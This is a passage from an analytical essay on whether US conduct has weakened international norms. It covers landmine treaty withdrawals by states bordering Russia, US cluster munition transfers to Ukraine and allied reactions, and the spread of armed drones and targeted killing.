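| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five gave notice more than three months before Hegseth signed his memo, so the memo cannot have caused their decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the departing governments said they were responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Governments do not always give their real reasons, and few would admit to copying an ally, but the stated reason fits the fact that all five border Russia.

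The events of 2020 also fit poorly with the erosion view. The Trump administration publicly rejected the ban's central rule and gave its reasons, a kind of refusal that, on that view, should invite imitation. No member left the treaty in the next five years. The five that later left were all EU states, and the EU had criticised the American decision on behalf of its members.

Supporters of the erosion view could point instead to the mines Biden sent to Ukraine four months before the first announcements. The United States had just treated mines as a legitimate answer to a Russian attack, and five governments that feared such an attack then reached the same conclusion. Some influence is hard to rule out, but the governments could have come to it by watching the war itself, in which both armies were using minefields.

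Fear of Russia explains which states left, but it explains less well why the five waited three years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Perhaps they needed time to judge how useful mines were in that war. Doubts about American protection after Trump returned to office may also have made them want more weapons of their own. If so, the United States influenced them by seeming an unreliable protector rather than by staying out of the ban. The joint announcement suggests that they also influenced one another, since a small state attracts less criticism when it leaves with others. That would be a reverse cascade, but it did not spread beyond these five neighbours.

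### Norway and the other allies

Before the exits, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the treaty. All 31 were allied with the United States and had seen the same changes in American policy, so the American example alone should have affected them in roughly the same way. Five of the six that share a land border with Russia left, and none of the other 25 did.

Norway is the exception. It borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so the threat from Russia does not by itself determine whether a state leaves. In August 2026 Norway committed 580 million kroner to protecting civilians from mines and other explosives, including work to strengthen the treaty.

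Norway differs from the others in several ways that could explain its choice. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres, so mines would be less useful to Norway. Moscow once ruled all or much of the territory of the other five, but it never ruled Norway. Norway was also one of the treaty's founders. It hosted the talks that settled the text in 1997 and joined in 1998, whereas Finland and Poland did not join until 2012. Governments that joined late may have had more doubts from the start.

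We cannot tell from one country which of these differences mattered. Norway's decision to stay supports the rivalry view if it stayed because it faces less danger, and the resilience view if it stayed because it had helped create the norm and cared about it. Finland and Norway would be the most useful pair to study closely, since both are rich Nordic democracies that border Russia, but they differ in both the length of that border and how long they had been in the treaty, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

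### Ukraine's claimed suspension

A state's withdrawal from the treaty takes effect six months after it gives notice, but if the state is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully leave while at war. It announced on 29 June 2025 that it would stop applying the treaty, and then claimed to have suspended it for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful. Canada and the UN also say that the treaty does not allow suspension, and its members' promise to comply "under any circumstances" is hard to reconcile with suspending it during a war.

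The rule is meant to hold members to the ban when breaking it is most tempting. It may also encourage threatened members to leave early, because a state cannot lawfully leave once it is at war. Estonia or Poland would have had good reason to leave in 2025 even if neither had immediate plans to lay mines.

Ukraine's reasons are close to the logic of retaliation in the rivalry view. Its foreign ministry complained that Russia's mass use of mines created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* reported growing signs of Ukrainian mine use by October 2025, though the scale was unclear. The American role was mostly practical, since supplying the mines made it easier for Ukraine, which already had a strong motive, to break the ban.

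### Since the exits

UN officials and many other members criticised the withdrawals, but none of the five governments reversed course. Poland and Finland, which had destroyed their stocks as members, now plan to make millions of new mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). A treaty's effects can outlast a government's commitment to it, because a state that has destroyed its mines has to rebuild an industry before it can use them again. A state that had given up software for selecting targets could restore it much more easily.

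American critics expected Hegseth's memo to bring further departures. Patrick Leahy, a former senator and longtime campaigner against mines, said that it "invites other nations to do the same". A year later no sixth withdrawal had taken effect. Five states have left the treaty and Lebanon has joined, taking the membership from 166 to 162. Lebanon joined soon after a war with Israel, which has never accepted the ban, so a threatened state can evidently still choose the treaty. Lebanon may have done so because much of its land is mined and its army would gain little from laying more.

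A year is a short time, and governments may still cite the American policy when they next decide on mines. Most of the remaining members have no hostile neighbour likely to invade, so they have given up little by staying in the treaty so far.

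## Cluster munitions: a ban tested by American transfers to Ukraine

The United States mostly stayed outside the landmine treaty and changed its own rules, but it went further with cluster munitions. From July 2023 it shipped them to Ukraine, apparently sending some through the territory of allies that had promised never to help anyone use them. Neither the United States nor Ukraine belongs to the treaty banning cluster munitions, so neither broke it. After 2001, the CIA's autocratic partners became more abusive once they took part in its programme. The Ukraine transfers show whether taking part in a smaller way drew democratic allies away from a ban they had signed.

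### Why unexploded bomblets matter

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value it against spread-out targets such as trenches and columns of vehicles, where one cluster shell can replace several ordinary ones. Nobody can aim the individual bomblets, so an attack near a town is likely to hit civilians. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and may go off years later when a farmer or a child disturbs them.

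Even a low failure rate leaves many of these duds behind. An M270 launcher carries 12 rockets, and each rocket of the older M26 type holds 644 bomblets, so a full salvo scatters 7,728. If 1% fail, about 77 live bomblets remain on the ground. At 2.35%, the highest rate the Pentagon gave for the shells it sent Ukraine in 2023, about 180 do. Soft ground, snow and trees cushion the landing, so failure rates tend to be higher in the field than in tests.

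*Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and that 87% of those whose status was recorded were civilians. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that attacks caused 946 of these casualties and unexploded bomblets caused 117. Unexploded bomblets do most of their harm later, and they still kill and maim people in Laos, which American aircraft bombed until 1973.

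### The 2008 Convention and its disputed clause

Norway began talks on a ban in 2007, after governments had failed to agree on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As with landmines, the supporters wrote their own treaty without the main users, and they adopted it in Dublin in May 2008 as the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It entered into force in August 2010. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapon, or help anyone else to do so.

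The ban exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each is heavy, seeks out a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Some European companies make such shells. Egypt's delegate complained in 2023 that the drafters had "deliberately designed" the treaty around some states' production, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Egypt's complaint about who benefits is fair, but two sensor-guided bomblets leave far fewer duds than several dozen simple ones.

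The United States stayed out of the talks but lobbied its allies about them, above all over "interoperability", the ability of its forces to fight alongside theirs, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. The drafters responded with Article 21, which requires members to urge other states to join and to do their best to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The article also lets members' forces take part in operations with non-members that might use them. Members still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is entirely their own.

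Members of the treaty disagree about how much they may help allies that use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch and many governments hold that a member may join an operation with such an ally but may not help with the munitions themselves, for example by storing them or letting them through its territory. Australia's 2012 law lets visiting forces keep the munitions on Australian soil. Canada's 2014 law allows Canadian officers serving with an ally to direct operations in which that ally uses them. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in the treaty talks, left the foreign ministry in protest at the draft of the Canadian law.

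The treaty's definition of "transfer" adds to the difficulty because it involves both moving the weapon across a border and handing over ownership and control. Moving a shell across Germany while the US Army still owns it may therefore not count as a transfer through Germany, and the dispute is then about whether Germany has assisted a transfer.

### American policy, from the 2008 promise to the transfers

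Robert Gates, then defense secretary, signed an American alternative to the ban in June 2008, weeks after the ban's text was agreed in Dublin. He called cluster munitions legitimate and useful weapons, but promised that after 2018 American forces would use only those that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Congress has also restricted exports every year since 2009.

For a while the United States treated cluster munitions much as it had treated mines. It used them heavily in Iraq in 2003, then hardly at all, apart from a strike in Yemen in 2009. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016. But in November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline to stop using the older munitions, which was a year away. The military had not developed enough safer replacements, so commanders could approve the use of the old stock until it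 had.

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send cluster shells to Ukraine. Its main reason was that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells in the middle of a counter-offensive, and cluster shells would fill the gap until factories caught up. Officials added that Ukraine would be firing on its own land, and that Russia had been using cluster munitions since the start of the invasion, with dud rates they put at 30% to 40%. The Pentagon put the dud rate of the American shells at 2.35% but did not publish the tests behind that figure.

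That figure was still more than twice the 1% that the export rules allow. Biden got around the rules with a provision that lets a president declare a transfer vital to American security, and he approved at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye seeks to transfer US cluster munitions to Ukraine* (2026). The Pentagon had said hundreds of thousands of rounds were available, but Washington never disclosed how many it sent. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them in cities where civilians lived, and American officials said it had kept to the limits, according to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*.

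The Trump administration has since moved further from the ban. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. In December 2025 the United States voted against the yearly UN resolution supporting the Convention, after abstaining every year since the first one in 2015. Only Russia also voted against it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual report, *Cluster Munition Monitor*.

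### What the allies said, and what they let through

Several allies objected within days of the July 2023 announcement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, pointed out that his country belonged to a treaty that bans the weapon and discourages its use. Spain's defence minister said such bombs should not go to Ukraine under any circumstances. Canada and New Zealand also said they opposed the use of cluster munitions. These governments all supported Ukraine, and they criticised their most powerful ally on the eve of a NATO summit.

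None of them appears to have made Washington pay for the decision. The shipments went on for more than a year after the objections.

Germany's ministers said that their country, as a member of the Convention, would not send cluster munitions itself. But the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the Convention as foreign minister in 2008, said Germany could not block the United States in the present situation. At least some of the shells then appear to have passed through Germany, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), the campaign behind the Monitor. The American government has refused to say which countries the shipments crossed.

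Members have pushed harder in other circumstances. The United States removed its cluster munitions from bases in Norway and Britain in 2010, when the treaty was new and nobody urgently needed them. Responsible Statecraft also reports that leaked diplomatic cables suggest the United States may have kept stocks in Germany, Italy and Spain. A host government can evidently get the weapons removed from its territory, but no member is known to have tried to stop the shipments to Ukraine. Doing so would have delayed ammunition for a country under attack, a much more serious consequence than Norway faced in 2010.

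In the newest case, the State Department told Congress in August 2026 that it was ready to let Türkiye pass 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells to Ukraine. The Congressional Record (2026) lists a Bulgarian company among those that would handle the deal. Bulgaria belongs to the Convention, which obliges members to prevent and punish forbidden acts by people and companies under their jurisdiction. Human Rights Watch also counts 70 missiles and puts the total at more than ten million bomblets. Even a 1% failure rate would leave about 100,000 duds. The shells are of a type that the US Army retired in 1994.

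The notice justifies the sale partly on the ground that Ukraine already has "munitions of the same or essentially similar type". Ukraine was using such weapons before 2023, but the American shipments added greatly to its stock. The earlier transfer therefore makes the later one easier to defend, as the erosion view would predict, though Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States have not joined the treaty.

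Press reports also described a Greek plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another member. The Monitor could not confirm that the shipment took place.

### How the UN votes moved

If the transfers had weakened support for the ban, the drop should be visible in votes on the yearly UN resolution, among other places. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full General Assembly votes about a month later.

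| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour, counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2021 | 140 | 1 | 39 | 78% |
| Assembly, 2021 | 146 | 1 | 37 | 79% |
| Committee, November 2023 | 139 | 1 | 35 | 79% |
| Committee, November 2024 | 139 | 1 | 38 | 78% |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 121 | 1 | 33 | 78% |
| Committee, 2025 | 131 | 2 | 41 | 75% |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 138 | 2 | 35 | 79% |

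Votes in favour dropped to 121 in December 2024, but 38 states did not vote that day, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *Implementation of the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024). The share in favour among states that took part was about the same as before the transfers. It was lower only in the 2025 committee vote, and it recovered in the Assembly vote soon afterwards, even though the United States had by then moved from abstaining to voting no. Of the 138 states in favour in December 2025, 25 were not members of the convention.

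The votes are a weak test, because a government gives up nothing by voting for a resolution it already supports. But they are some evidence against a rapid erosion of support. If American refusal weakened other states' support, an open American "no" should have made it easier for other doubtful governments to vote no, and so far none has done so.

Membership has barely changed either. South Sudan joined in August 2023, the month after the American announcement, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025. With Lithuania's departure, the treaty now has 112 members. A draft report for its review conference in September 2026 describes "slower accession rates", though these may mean only that the willing states joined long ago. Large military powers are still outside the treaty, and so are nine of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, Türkiye and the United States.

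### Lithuania leaves

In July 2024 Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the government gave formal notice that September. The withdrawal, the first from the convention, took effect on 6 March 2025, a few months before the first states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. The government argued that Russia was using cluster munitions freely while Lithuania had denied itself a useful means of defence.

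Lithuania's vote to leave came a year after the United States had publicly defended cluster shells as a way to stop a Russian attack, so the order of events fits the erosion view. But of the 24 NATO members in the Convention in 2024, only Lithuania left. Of the other five NATO countries that border Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined, and Norway, which had led the talks that produced the Convention, stayed in. Lithuania may have been influenced more by the countries it would fight alongside than by the United States.

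At least 47 countries criticised Lithuania's decision to withdraw, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). The treaty's members collectively chose softer language. The UN General Assembly's *Implementation of the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025) records that they "deeply regretted" the withdrawal, but the same sentence describes Lithuania as exercising its sovereignty. Lithuania did not reconsider, and twelve days after its withdrawal took effect, it joined Poland, Latvia and Estonia in recommending that all four leave the landmine treaty. The other three had probably noticed that Lithuania left a ban on a hated weapon and suffered only criticism, but whether this influenced them is a guess.

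### Use and production outside the treaty

No member is known to have used cluster munitions since joining, but non-members have used them often. In the year to mid-2026 the Monitor confirmed use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and Thailand. Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in their 2025 border conflict. Someone also used them in Mali, a member, in May 2026, but the Monitor could not establish who. Nor could it verify allegations that Israel used them in Lebanon, or that Israel, the United States or both used them in Iran, one of its researchers told The National (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026).

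There is little sign of American influence in most of this use. Russia was using cluster munitions long before the transfers, and Thailand had used them against Cambodia in 2011. Iran is an enemy of the United States and probably did not need its example. These states were all fighting an opponent, which is consistent with the rivalry view.

American influence is easier to find in production. The Monitor found evidence of new production in nine countries, all non-members. One of them, Israel, had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but production there resumed because the Pentagon placed an order. A leading state can thus erode a ban through its purchases, without persuading anyone.

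Still, some non-members treat the weapon as shameful when an enemy uses it against them. Israel and Cambodia both protested its alleged use against them in 2025. Israel signed its contract with the Pentagon that September, so its protest had little effect on its choices. Governments can use a norm to accuse an enemy and ignore it when they buy weapons, so protests by non-members are weaker evidence than restraint by members.

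### Whether the objections upheld the ban

There is a reasonable case that the norm against cluster munitions survived the American transfers. The convention's members kept calling the weapon unacceptable, even while a close ally was supplying it to a country they all wanted to win. None of them used, made or transferred it. The United States also behaved as if it expected criticism. It explained its decision at length, promised low dud rates and asked Ukraine for written limits on use. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, these efforts are evidence of a norm, because they would have been unnecessary without one.

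The counterargument is that objecting took little effort, and that the members who could have done something practical did not. Article 21 requires members to make their best efforts to discourage use of the weapon. If trucks or trains full of shells crossed Germany as reported, the few critical statements that came before are difficult to describe as best efforts, and German territory was used to help supply one of the largest uses of cluster munitions since the treaty came into force.

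Both are partly right, because they concern different parts of the rule. The ban on a member's own use looks as strong as it was in 2022. The ban on helping others was already weak because governments had deliberately weakened it in 2008 to protect their alliance with the United States, so the transfers exposed this weakness more than they created it. That judgment would change if a member began to do things it had previously thought illegal. It is not clear that Germany did, since its position on transit was never well tested before 2023.

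Governments here mostly lacked the fear of legal complicity that Schmidt and Sikkink credit with much of the European resistance over torture. A government that lets cluster shells cross its territory can argue under Article 21 that it broke no law, and no court or committee is responsible for ruling on that argument.

The Bulgarian company's part in the Turkish deal is harder to excuse under Article 21, because a commercial sale is not a joint military operation. Congress did not formally object within its 15-day review period, and Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said negotiations were continuing, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*. If the sale goes ahead with the company involved, Bulgaria will have to decide whether its law forbids it.

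## Drone strikes: did American practice set the rule for others?

Governments that objected to American landmines or cluster munitions could cite a treaty, but no treaty deals specifically with armed drones. The general law on using force abroad also left room for argument when the United States began using drones to kill terrorism suspects after 2001. Drones are therefore the closest of the older cases to military AI. If the first major user's practice becomes the rule wherever governments have not agreed on one, that should have happened with drones.

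Drones, the practice of killing suspects outside recognised battlefields, and the legal argument for it could each have spread from the United States. A state can adopt one without the others. For example, the Maldives uses its Turkish drones to patrol the sea, and Russian agents used poison to kill Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006.

### Who acquired armed drones, and why

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, and 18 more countries acquired them by 2019, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list kept by the British campaign group Drone Wars, now covers 54 countries. It includes larger aircraft that return after each mission, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, but not the one-way attack drones common in Ukraine, some of which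 can now find targets by themselves.

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than governments that mixed the two systems, and a country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it obtained the most advanced models.

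Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied only armed drones, from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to whether it sought or obtained them. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which the study attributes to China's entry into the export market. Security threats also mattered, and states that sought status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

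The finding on status comes closest to supporting the erosion view. A government that buys drones for prestige has presumably noticed that powerful states own them, and Drone Wars suspects this motive in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan. But such studies compare countries that all saw the same American strikes. They can show which governments were more willing to buy drones, but not how many would have bought them if the United States had never armed one.

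### Export limits and Chinese sales

American restraint affected who sold drones more than whether they spread. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, are meant to avoid exporting missiles, including large drones, that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. China is not a formal member and says its export models fall just below the limits. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann report that China sold armed drones to 11 of the 18 countries that first acquired them between 2011 and 2019, and that nine of the 11 were not democracies. The United States sold them to only one of the 18, France.

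Washington's 2015 export policy also required buyers to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Washington can enforce such terms by cutting off spare parts and ammunition, while China sets no comparable restrictions. Buyers who disliked the American terms could therefore buy drones elsewhere.

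In October 2016 the Obama administration tried to spread its standards through a joint declaration on exporting and using armed drones. More than 40 governments joined at the start. They agreed that international law applies to armed drones and that exporters should consider whether a buyer has kept its past commitments. The declaration was not binding, and China and Israel, the other main exporters at the time, stayed out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted the text in *Drone Proliferation* (2017) and urged the first Trump administration to recruit more signatories and loosen American export rules. No detailed standards appear to have followed.

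The administration mostly took the second piece of advice. In July 2020 it reinterpreted the 1987 agreement to make drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour, including the Reaper, easier to export. By then Turkey was overtaking both countries as a seller. Chinese sales had peaked in 2014, and Turkey was the largest supplier by 2021, according to CNAS (2024). Drone Wars counts 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

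American limits on drone exports therefore did little to restrain buyers once other countries were selling drones. The limits may even have helped China enter the market, as E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues, though China was already developing its own drones and would probably have sold them anyway.

### The forecast that strikes would not spread

*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) gave practical reasons to doubt that other countries could copy American drone strikes. A single high-end drone needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and striking far from home also takes satellites that cost billions of dollars. Their longer study, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt advanced drones.

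Gilli and Gilli wrongly concluded that drone strikes would not proliferate. Eleven countries had carried out strikes by 2019, according to the MIT Center for International Studies, and Drone Wars describes many more since. Most newcomers did not need what Gilli and Gilli had described. They bought simpler aircraft together with training, and in Azerbaijan and Libya foreign contractors may have flown them. Few countries can match the American ability to kill someone on the other side of the world, but most newcomers had no reason to try, because they used drones close to home, usually against fighters with weak air defences.

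### From critic of targeted killing to its main user

A targeted killing is the intentional use of lethal force against a particular person or small group not in the attacker's custody. Israel carried out such killings long before the United States did so openly. In April 1988 Israeli commandos shot Khalil al-Wazir, a senior Palestinian leader, at his home in Tunis. The UN Security Council condemned the raid by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. As late as July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel called such killings extrajudicial and said his government did not support them.

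The United States followed a smaller state, Israel, in using targeted killing. American drones made their first strike in Afghanistan in November 2001, and a year later the CIA used one to kill an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen, outside any recognised battlefield. Israel was also first to have a public legal defence. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that such killings could be lawful under certain conditions, when American officials were still refusing to confirm their own.

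Banka and Quinn argue in *Killing Norms Softly* that this secrecy helped the practice gain acceptance. They describe an American norm against targeted killing that lasted from 1976, when President Gerald Ford banned assassination, until 2001. The government then kept the strikes officially secret but allowed leaks and selective disclosure, so people got used to them before anyone in authority had to defend them. By contrast, exposure of the CIA prisons turned allies against that programme.

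Human Rights Watch and others pressed for an explanation, and in 2010 Harold Koh, by then the State Department's legal adviser, gave one. He said the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, an enemy without conventional forces that hid among civilians, and that targeting particular people spared others. Koh had ridiculed the Bybee memorandum on torture, so the administration had lawyers who took international law seriously. But, as Carpenter had warned, the activists' pressure led the government to openly claim a right it had been exercising quietly, which gave other governments an argument they could quote.

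### Who used the American argument

Close allies borrowed the most from American practice. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not approved military action. Prime Minister David Cameron called this a new departure. His government's letter to the Security Council justified the strike as self-defence against attacks Khan was planning and as defence of Iraq, and did not cite American precedent.

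The United States, Britain and Australia later converged in their legal reasoning. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at the British Foreign Office, proposed principles under which an attack could count as "imminent" even if nobody knew where or when it would happen. The State Department's legal adviser endorsed his approach in April 2016, the British attorney general in January 2017 and the Australian attorney general that April. The idea came from a British lawyer and gained force when Washington adopted it, so this was not quite imitation of the United States, but the three governments were clearly building one position.

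Turkey has come closest to repeating the American wording. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council in a letter that it could strike in Syria because the Syrian government was "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. In July 2015 Turkey wrote that Syria was "neither capable of nor willing" to do so. Turkey's armed drones entered service the next year, and it has since used them against Kurdish fighters at home, in Syria and in Iraq. But Turkey had been sending troops into northern Iraq against the same enemy since the 1980s, so the American letter gave it a better argument for something it already did.

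Pakistan publicly condemned American strikes on its territory while some of its officials privately accepted them. In March 2014 it sponsored a resolution at the UN Human Rights Council that called for drone strikes to comply with international law. The resolution passed by 27 votes to 6, with the United States, Britain and France among those opposed. Eighteen months later Pakistan carried out its own first drone strike, against militants inside Pakistan, with an aircraft apparently based on a Chinese design. The strike was consistent with its earlier position, because it had objected to foreign strikes without its consent.

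Nigeria has also used its drones mainly at home, against Boko Haram and other armed groups. A government does not need an American justification for cross-border strikes to attack targets on its own territory, and Nigeria does not appear to have used one. Strikes at home can still be unlawful or careless. In December 2023 a drone killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival, and in April 2026 an attack near the village of Jilli killed at least 100, according to local and human rights groups.

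China considered following the American example but decided against it. In 2013 a senior Chinese police official said his force had considered using a drone to kill Naw Kham, a drug lord hiding in the Myanmar borderlands and wanted for murdering 13 Chinese sailors, but had chosen to capture him instead. Drone Wars still finds no indication that China has carried out a drone strike in a conflict.

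Objections came mostly from parliaments, campaigners and the states where the strikes took place. In February 2014 the European Parliament voted 534 to 49 to urge EU members not to carry out unlawful targeted killings or help other states do so. Governments allied with the United States objected much less. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, France, Germany and Britain issued a joint statement that did not mention the killing.

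### A new norm, or an old one under strain

Jose (2017), in *Not completely the new normal*, sees the United States as the promoter of a new norm that permits targeted killing. In this account, American lawyers did not reject the law of war but argued that it had to cover a new kind of enemy, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would call a dispute about how a norm applies. The turning point came in May 2011, when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. The legal arguments were the same as before, but the reaction changed. The UN had often criticised targeted killing, yet its secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, said he was "very much relieved". Researchers at the British House of Commons Library warned that any state might treat the killing as a precedent, at least against terrorists.

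Jose then describes how Human Rights Watch stopped trying to block the practice outright and worked to limit it. The group wanted to end the CIA's role, and publicised a December 2013 strike that may have killed up to 12 civilians in a Yemeni wedding procession. Washington granted some of its demands. Jose concludes that a norm was emerging but not yet established, and that the wide acceptance of 2011 may have been temporary.

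That caution is wise, because bin Laden was an unusual target. Few governments wanted to defend his rights, and the 2014 votes in Geneva and the European Parliament show that approval of his death did not extend to the whole drone campaign. However, the episode shows a weakness in the idea that disputes about how a norm applies leave the norm intact, because governments can stretch a rule to allow far more killing without formally changing it.

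Großklaus (2018), in *The Intertextuality of Global Norms*, agrees that targeted killing is becoming normal but denies that the United States suddenly broke a healthy norm after 2001. He traces the taboo on assassination to the idea that killing by treachery is uncivilised and to the protection that states gave one another's rulers. The taboo held while both supported it.

During the Cold War, he argues, governments relied almost entirely on the second. Western states dealt with assassination through extradition treaties that gave special protection to heads of state. Several post-colonial governments preferred to talk about sovereignty, having come to power through movements that used assassination. In the Security Council debate on al-Wazir's killing, African and Middle Eastern delegates condemned it as an assassination, while Western delegates discussed only the violation of Tunisia's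 territory, and the resolution did not use the word "assassination". Later, when governments claimed that protecting people from terrorists mattered more than sovereignty, little of the taboo remained to stop them, a process he calls friction rather than erosion.

Großklaus explains well why resistance was weak. He explains the timing less well, since decades of weakening had not led the United States to kill suspects routinely before September 2001. His account is mostly compatible with Jose's, which describes who pushed for the change.

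In 2022, the paper *Membership has its privileges* argued that the damage was still contained. States had used targeted killing against armed groups but did not accept it against one another, so their shared interest worked as a "firewall". But on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader of Iran. Duroy and Trenta, in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), write that neither country had directly killed a sitting head of state before, and that officials justified the killing by his record rather than by law. They blame two decades of muted reactions, each of which made the next killing easier. They do not think the norm is dead, since many states still denounce assassination when they are the victims.

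Khamenei was killed at the start of a war, so governments can still treat his killing as an act of war rather than a rule for peacetime. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a firm line between terrorists and state leaders, because the argument for killing terrorists had been that they were not states.

### Can routine practice set a norm without debate?

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that armed forces develop procedural norms, or working standards for how to do a job properly, simply by designing weapons, training crews and using the weapons. These standards can conflict with fundamental norms, such as the protection of civilians, without anyone having debated them. Most theories of norms start with somebody arguing for one, and Bode and Huelss thought scholars paid too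 much attention to public deliberation and fundamental norms.

Their later book applies this to air defence. Missile batteries that can identify and shoot down incoming aircraft have been in service for decades, and the operator's role has shrunk to watching a screen and deciding within seconds whether to intervene. Many armies bought such systems and accepted this limited role as normal, so a low standard of human control already existed in practice when diplomats began discussing it.

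The nearest equivalent for drones is the "signature strike", in which American crews attacked unidentified people because their behaviour resembled that of militants. Human Rights Watch objected that carrying a gun proves little in places where men routinely do so. No conference agreed to the method, yet the Nigerian army gave a similar explanation for the festival strike of 2023, saying its forces had mistaken people's pattern of activity for that of bandits.

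This supports Bode and Huelss's account of how a practice arises, but not the claim that other states learned it from the United States. Any army that watches strangers from above, without informants who can name them, will be tempted to judge them by how they move. Different countries using such equipment may therefore develop the same habit without an example to copy. Similar behaviour becomes a norm only if people regard it as proper. Better evidence of a norm would be governments defending a strike by saying that this is how such strikes are done, which they rarely do.

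The theory is more convincing where many states buy the same system with the same manuals and training, as with air defence. Turkish drones came with Turkish instructors, so if recent buyers adopted Turkish procedures along with the aircraft, Turkey has probably influenced them more than the United States has.

### American rules, tightened and loosened

While the legal argument stayed much the same, each president changed the rules for strikes outside war zones.

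| Policy | Whom American forces could target | Protection for civilians | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, May 2013 | People who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans | Near certainty that no civilian would be hurt | Senior officials in Washington, and sometimes the president |
| Trump, October 2017 | A wider range of militants, under plans for each country | Near certainty for women and children, often a lower standard for men | Mostly commanders, once officials had approved the plan |
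| Biden, October 2022 | Again, people who posed a continuing, imminent threat | Near certainty for all civilians | The president approved the targets |
| Trump, early 2025 | Again a wider range | Not public | Mostly commanders |

Other governments did not visibly follow the United States when it tightened its rules in 2013 or loosened them in 2017. Britain did not adopt Obama's "near certainty" rule, and no wave of looser rules followed the 2017 change. Other governments knew Obama's main standards, because the White House published a summary in May 2013, although it withheld the full policy until 2016. They probably did not follow because a country's rules depend far more on the war it is fighting than on an American memorandum.

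The second Trump administration has stretched the legal argument. Since September 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the government says carry drugs, and it told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Colombia's president condemned the strikes. Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected smuggling boats because its officials thought the attacks illegal, although the American secretary of state denied this. If the reports are accurate, an ally that had accepted the argument when it was applied to terrorists balked when Washington applied it to smugglers, partly because it feared complicity, as some European governments had over torture.

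### How much would have happened anyway

Armed drones would almost certainly have spread without the American strikes, though perhaps some years later. Israel was already using them, Chinese and Turkish companies wanted customers, and many governments were fighting insurgents. Michael Horowitz has said that the spread is "inevitable because of Chinese exports", according to Perry World House's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. The American campaign drew attention to the weapon, but so did Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in 2020, which made Turkish drones famous.

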